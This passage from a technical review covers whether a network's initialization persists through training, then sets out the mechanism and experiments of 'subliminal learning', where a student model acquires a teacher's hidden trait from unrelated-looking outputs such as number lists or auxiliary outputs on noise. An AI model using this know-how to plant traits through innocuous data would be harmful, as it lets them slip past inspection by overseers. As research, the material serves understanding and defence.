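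Wu and colleagues also followed two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights, through training. The corrected similarity between the models rose to 0.43 by 5.6 percent of training, then fell to 0.34 by the end. So longer training doesn't always make models more alike, at least when they differ in size.

### A difference between seeds need not come from the initial function

Suzuki and colleagues could tell apart models that started from identical weights, and so had the same initial function, but saw the data in a different order. On token counts, their classifier distinguished these models better than it distinguished models that differed only in initial weights. Small changes early in a run can alter the rest of training, so a difference between trained models doesn't show that part of the initial function survived.

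*The FID Lottery* (2026) separates these sources for image generators. It reports the standard deviation across training runs of the FID score, which measures image quality as a distance between generated and real images. The standard deviation was 0.294 when only the initial weights changed, 0.336 when only the training noise changed, 0.221 when only the data changed, and 0.438 when all three changed. Initialization thus matters about as much as random choices that leave the initial function unchanged.

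Li and colleagues used a stricter test of memory, checking whether a trained model resembles its own initialization more than another seed's. The prediction for a local kernel is even more specific. Far from the data, two trained models should differ just as they did before training. Neither classifier accuracy nor the spread of a quality score tests this prediction.

### Seeds on unfamiliar inputs

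Studies of generalization outside the training distribution find large differences between seeds. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports an effect of initialization on such inputs large enough that its statistical model gives each seed its own baseline. This is consistent with the prediction from linear models that training data constrain a model less on inputs unlike the training data. The differences could also arise if networks learned different features from different seeds and retained nothing of their initial functions.

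A network is certifiably robust at an image if a proof shows that no change below a given size alters the predicted class. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tests whether seeds that give high certified robustness on one test set also do so on a second. The correlation between the two sets was at least 96.6 percent for MNIST digits, but as low as 31.1 percent for a dataset called Mars Frost. A seed's advantage can therefore depend heavily on the test images, even when the training method is the same.

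### Comparing like with like

The persistent trace in Li and colleagues' models is compatible with the convergence in Suzuki and colleagues' models. Li and colleagues stopped at about 10 billion tokens and tested on random input. Suzuki and colleagues took their first measurement at that point, using web text, and their models were easier to tell apart then than later. Even a lazy model would lose most of its initial function on text that its training data cover well, so some of that function could remain on other inputs despite convergence on such text.

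The weight decay settings give a rough estimate of how long a trace of the initialization should last. Suzuki and colleagues used a decay coefficient of 0.1, a peak learning rate of 0.0005 and about 4 million tokens per step. If the learning rate averages half its peak, decay alone would leave a null component at about 94 percent of its initial size after 10 billion tokens, 55 percent after 100 billion and 0.3 percent after 1 trillion. A trace should therefore remain at 10 billion tokens even if longer training would erase it. This estimate leaves out the initial weights' indirect effect on later updates, which could last longer.

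The image classifier results are consistent with this, as far as they can be compared. With enough weight decay and large enough steps, the initial scale stopped affecting accuracy on ordinary photographs. Without them, its effect was still visible after 5,000 epochs. But Das and colleagues did not test unfamiliar images, and Li and colleagues did not follow a model from its random weights to 1 trillion tokens, so these studies don't show whether a trace of the initial function remains on unfamiliar inputs after long training with weight decay.

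## Transfer between models that share an initialization

Long training may erase most of a network's initial function, but its initial weights can still matter when a second model starts from the same weights. In distillation, a student model trains to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can acquire a trait of its teacher from outputs that seem unrelated to it, an effect they named subliminal learning.

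Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, showed this transfer with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion weights. They gave one copy, the teacher, a hidden preference for cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A second copy, trained on these lists, chose cats as its favorite animal in 91.1 percent of its answers, compared with 2.9 percent for a copy trained on lists from a teacher without this preference.

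The linear account predicts this kind of transfer between models with the same initial weights, and how the transfer should weaken when those weights differ.

### The student moves by a projection of the teacher's movement

Take a teacher and a student that both follow the linearization at the same initial weights w₀, and suppose training moves the teacher to w₀ + Δ. The student then trains on the teacher's outputs at a new set of inputs, the distillation inputs. Because both models have the same f₀, the student's initial residual at a distillation input u is ∇f(u; w₀)·Δ. The smallest change in the weights that removes all these residuals is PΔ, where P projects onto the span of the distillation inputs' tangent features. The inner product of the two models' movements is

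Δ·PΔ = ‖PΔ‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore never moves against the teacher, and it stays where it is only if Δ lies entirely in the null space of the distillation inputs. With small steps, partial training multiplies each component of PΔ by a factor between 0 and 1, so the inner product can't be negative earlier in training either.

In the linear example, the teacher starts with weights (1, 0), trains on the input (3, 4) with target 10, and moves by (0.84, 1.12). A student with the same starting weights that is trained to match the teacher's output on the input (1, 0) moves by (0.84, 0). Its output on (3, 4) rises from 3 to 5.52, which is 36 percent of the teacher's improvement, although the student isn't trained on that input or its target. If the student were trained to match the teacher on (4, −3) instead, it wouldn't move, because the teacher's output on that input didn't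 change.

A student that starts from different weights must also make up for the difference between its start and the teacher's. From (3, −1), it must lower its output at (1, 0) from 3 to the teacher's 1.84, so it moves by (−1.16, 0), against the teacher's movement. Its output at (3, 4) falls from 5 to 1.52, away from the target, and its second weight stays at its initial value of −1. In a network, the two models also have different tangent features, and the same weight can play unrelated roles in each.

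Even when the teacher and student share an initialization, the guarantee applies to the student's weights, not to its output on every input. If a teacher's weights move by (3, 1), its output for the feature vector (−1, 4) rises by 1. A student distilled only on the feature vector (1, 0) moves by (3, 0), so its output for (−1, 4) falls by 3.

### A theorem and an experiment with noise images

Cloud and colleagues proved a one-step version of this result for nonlinear networks. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) restate the theorem in *Learning Through Noise*. If teacher and student start from identical weights and the student takes a single gradient step on any outputs of the teacher, then the inner product of this step with the teacher's update is never negative.

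If the teacher also took one small gradient step, its update points in the direction that lowers its own loss fastest. A small student step whose inner product with that update is positive therefore lowers the teacher's loss too, even though the student never computes that loss. The theorem doesn't give the size of this decrease. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, add that the theorem covers only gradients at the shared starting weights, not those at later steps.

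Cloud and colleagues also designed a small experiment that later researchers have used to study the mechanism. The network has one output for each of the ten MNIST digits and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognize digits using only the digit outputs, but this changes its hidden layers and therefore its auxiliary outputs. A student with the same initial weights then trains on images of random noise to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs. The student's training includes no digit images, labels or digit outputs from the teacher.

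Kitkana and Arora repeated this experiment with 100 seeds. The students' accuracy on test digits averaged 55 percent, with a range of 26 to 76 percent, while chance is about 10 percent. In a similar network with one hidden layer, Li and colleagues measured 75.2 percent accuracy with a shared initialization and 9.5 percent with a different one. Training only the student's hidden layer gave 73.1 percent, while training only its auxiliary output weights did no better than leaving the network untrained.

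The output weights for the digits do not affect the auxiliary outputs, so they lie in the null space of the distillation data and keep their initial values. The student recognizes digits using these untrained weights.

### How much of the teacher's movement the student can recover

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, computed the projection for a network with 128 hidden units, six auxiliary outputs and 102,400 noise images, adding a tiny penalty for numerical stability. The projection kept 97 percent of the length of Δ and 93 percent of its first-order effect on digit recognition. As far as the linearization holds, the auxiliary outputs on noise therefore reveal nearly everything the teacher learned.

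Their second experiment is a harder test because the student is trained only on ordinary outputs for another task. They trained a network on images of digits and clothing, then made the teacher by training a copy further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. Starting from the original network, they trained the student to match the teacher's digit outputs on digit images.

In a network with four hidden units, the projection kept 45 percent of the swap's first-order effect, and the student confused the two kinds of clothing 41 percent as often as the teacher. Both figures have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The corresponding figures were both about 95 percent for a simulated quantum circuit with 540 trainable parameters, and both close to zero for two small convolutional networks. The linear prediction ranks these models correctly by amount of transfer and is close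 to the measured values.

Transfer worked less well when the teacher moved far from the shared initialization. As Zhang and Chen raised the teacher's learning rate in the noise experiment, the students first improved along with the teacher and then got worse. They attribute the decline to changes in the tangent features, because of which the projection at the starting weights poorly predicts the rest of training.

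### Why a shared start fixes the direction of transfer

Li and colleagues explain the noise experiment with a tangent kernel between different outputs. For one digit output at a digit image x and one auxiliary output at a noise image u, the kernel's value m is the inner product of their gradients with respect to the weights. When the teacher takes a training step on x, its auxiliary output at u changes in proportion to m. When the student takes a step to match this change, its digit output at x changes in proportion to m times the change it is matching. The student's digit output therefore changes in proportion to m², so it moves in the same direction as the teacher's whether m is positive or negative.

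With several outputs, m becomes a matrix M with one row per digit output and one column per auxiliary output. If both models take one step, with step sizes η_S and η_T, the student's digit outputs at x change by approximately

η_S η_T MMᵀg

where g is the direction in which the digit outputs would have to move to lower the teacher's loss fastest. The inner product of this change with g is η_S η_T‖Mᵀg‖², which can't be negative.

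The rank of MMᵀ is at most the number of auxiliary outputs, so a student with few of them can receive little of what the teacher learned. Accuracy in the experiments rose steeply with the first few auxiliary outputs and leveled off between five and ten. Noise images worked better than real digits. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise exciting the hidden features in more directions. In the linear account, inputs that span more dimensions also preserve more of Δ.

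The same calculation shows what happens with different starts. If the student's kernel value is m′ instead of m, the effect is proportional to mm′. (The two networks' initial disagreement on the noise images also moves the student, but it carries no information about the digits.) Averaged over independent random starts, the two cases give:

| | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Same start | (average of m)² + variance of m |
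| Different starts | (average of m)² |

In the digit network, the sign of m depends on the random output weights, so m averages zero and only models with a shared start show systematic transfer. If m were instead equally likely to be 1 or 3, the average effect would be 5 with a shared start and 4 with different starts. In this one-step calculation, a shared start always helps on average, but it is necessary for systematic transfer only if m has no consistent sign across initializations.

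### Which initial weights have to match

Brockers and colleagues tested this by giving the student new random weights in only some layers. New weights in one or both hidden layers weakened the transfer but didn't prevent it when the network had enough auxiliary outputs. New weights for the digit outputs left the student at chance, and new weights for the auxiliary outputs suppressed most of the transfer.

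The one-step calculation predicts this pattern. If teacher and student share both sets of output weights, m generally has a nonzero average over random hidden layers, but averaging over either set of output weights makes it zero. Brockers and colleagues also found some transfer to students with one layer more or less than the teacher, and even to a convolutional student, as long as the output weights matched. Li and colleagues call shared initialization a strict prerequisite, but their control changed the student's entire initialization, so it couldn't show that matching output weights are enough.

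A partial match also preserves part of the effect. Suppose the student's auxiliary output weights are the teacher's plus random noise r times as large. For small r, Brockers and colleagues derive that the cosine between the two models' movements falls at least by the factor

1/√(1 + r²)

which is about 0.89 for noise half as large as the weights. Training can then undo some of the mismatch, because the student's auxiliary output weights move back toward the teacher's.

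When Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer very wide, transfer collapsed even though the teacher and student started with all the same weights. This happened mainly because the student's auxiliary output weights drifted randomly during training.

### Whether the alignment lasts over many steps

After the first step, the student's features differ from those the teacher had at each point in its own training. Li and colleagues split the student's later updates into three parts. One still has the form MMᵀ, one comes from changes in the features, and one comes from the teacher's other training examples. They argue that the last two behave like noise and average out, but they don't prove it.

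Kitkana and Arora measured the alignment directly by comparing, at each step, the student's distillation gradient with the gradient that would improve its digit recognition. The inner product was positive on 78 percent of steps, but the average cosine was only 0.0075. That is small but not negligible, since two random directions in a network with about 270,000 weights typically have a cosine of around 0.002 in magnitude.

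They then removed the component of the distillation gradient that helped with digit recognition whenever the inner product was positive. Accuracy fell from 55 to 10 percent, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the weak alignment causes the transfer, though the result slightly overstates the role of alignment because the intervention removed only the helpful components and left the harmful ones.

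### Language models with different initial weights

Experiments with language models usually start from a shared pretrained model, so they can't show whether the initial random weights matter or only what pretraining added to them. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the two using families of models whose initial weights and pretraining data vary independently. They trained two new models because the released Pythia models that were supposed to differ only in their initial weights turned out not to.

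They fine-tuned teachers to prefer a particular animal, had them generate number sequences, and trained students on the filtered sequences. They trained controls on sequences from the same base model without the preference. The table gives the share of students that assigned the animal a higher probability than every control did. For those students, it also gives the median gain over matched controls.

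| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain among those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initialization, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initialization, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo-1B** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initialization, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
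| Different initialization, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |

In every row, far more runs beat all the controls than expected by chance. Transfer also occurred between Pythia models with 160 and 410 million weights, and between Pythia and OLMo. The models in each pair can't share an initialization because their weight matrices have different sizes, so subliminal learning doesn't require a shared initialization.

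The medians overstate the typical gain because they exclude runs that didn't beat every control. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came from long student training, which made the students somewhat worse at modeling language.

Cloud and colleagues' theorem applies only to the same-model rows. In the other rows with a shared initialization, pretraining had moved the two models apart before distillation began. For Pythia models trained with different data orders, sharing the initial random weights still raised the proportion of successful runs from 19 to 47 percent and the median gain from 0.8 to 6.0 points. For OLMo models, sharing them didn't change the proportion, and the median gain was slightly lower. The two comparisons aren't equivalent, because the Pythia models were trained on the same text in different orders, while the OLMo models were trained on different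 text, which may have moved them further apart.

The one-step calculation allows for both results. If similar training text gives different models similar relations between tokens, m can have a consistent sign across initializations, and some transfer occurs without a shared initialization. The variance term adds to this transfer only if the models still share the random part of m after pretraining. This explanation is possible but untested, because Tang and colleagues didn't measure these kernels.

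Two other experiments fit it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) extracted directions in the hidden activations that make a model express a trait. Adding such a direction made trait-biased text easier to predict, and did so more reliably when the same model had written the text than when another model had. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) added random noise to all the weight matrices of a model and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Transfer became much stronger, as we would expect if the noise increased the variance of m. If that is the reason, adding separate noise to the teacher and the student should not strengthen transfer in this way.

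### When the student sees the teacher's probabilities

Sharing a model with the teacher no longer gave students an advantage when Tang and colleagues used a richer training signal. Each student generated its own continuations of ordinary text and was trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Every student preferred the teacher's favored animal more than its control did, whether or not it shared the teacher's initialization, data order or corpus. In a wider set of comparisons, the preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

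This training can transmit the preference openly, because the teacher's probabilities include the probability of the animal's name. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, Tang and colleagues removed the names of ten animals from the loss. Transfer within the same model fell sharply but didn't disappear, while transfer from the 160-million-weight Pythia model to the 410-million-weight one almost disappeared. At least for this pair, transfer between different models depended mostly on the animal names, while a same-model student could still learn the preference from other tokens.

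### A shared start doesn't determine the strength of transfer

The theorem applies at every pretraining checkpoint, as long as teacher and student start from the same one. Yet Tang and colleagues found that preferences transferred only weakly through number sequences at early checkpoints of Pythia-160M, with a sharp increase later in pretraining. The early teachers had learned the preference almost perfectly, so a weak preference in the teacher can't explain the weak transfer. When the student came from a fixed late checkpoint, transfer was generally stronger from later teachers. It was also generally stronger to later students when the teacher came from a fixed late checkpoint. The abilities to transmit and acquire a preference through numbers therefore both develop during pretraining.

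Transfer also depends on which weights are trained. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) uses the student's own base model as the teacher, with an added instruction to love an animal. The teacher's weights therefore don't change, and the theorem doesn't directly apply. Some students learned nothing from such a teacher's numbers under the usual training method, even though a search for the instruction that best explained the numbers recovered the animal's name. Training only the embedding table, or adding extra tokens to the student's instructions, produced transfer in some of these models. In the linear account, either change gives the student different tangent features, and so a different projection.

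The product mm′ also can't explain why Tang and colleagues often found much stronger transfer in one direction than in the other, because it stays the same when teacher and student swap roles. For example, the Pythia-160M checkpoint at 85,000 steps was a better teacher than student. Tang and colleagues accounted for about 95 to 98 percent of the variation in transfer between checkpoints from the same pretraining run by giving each checkpoint one strength as a teacher and another as a student, and correcting for how close the two checkpoints were.
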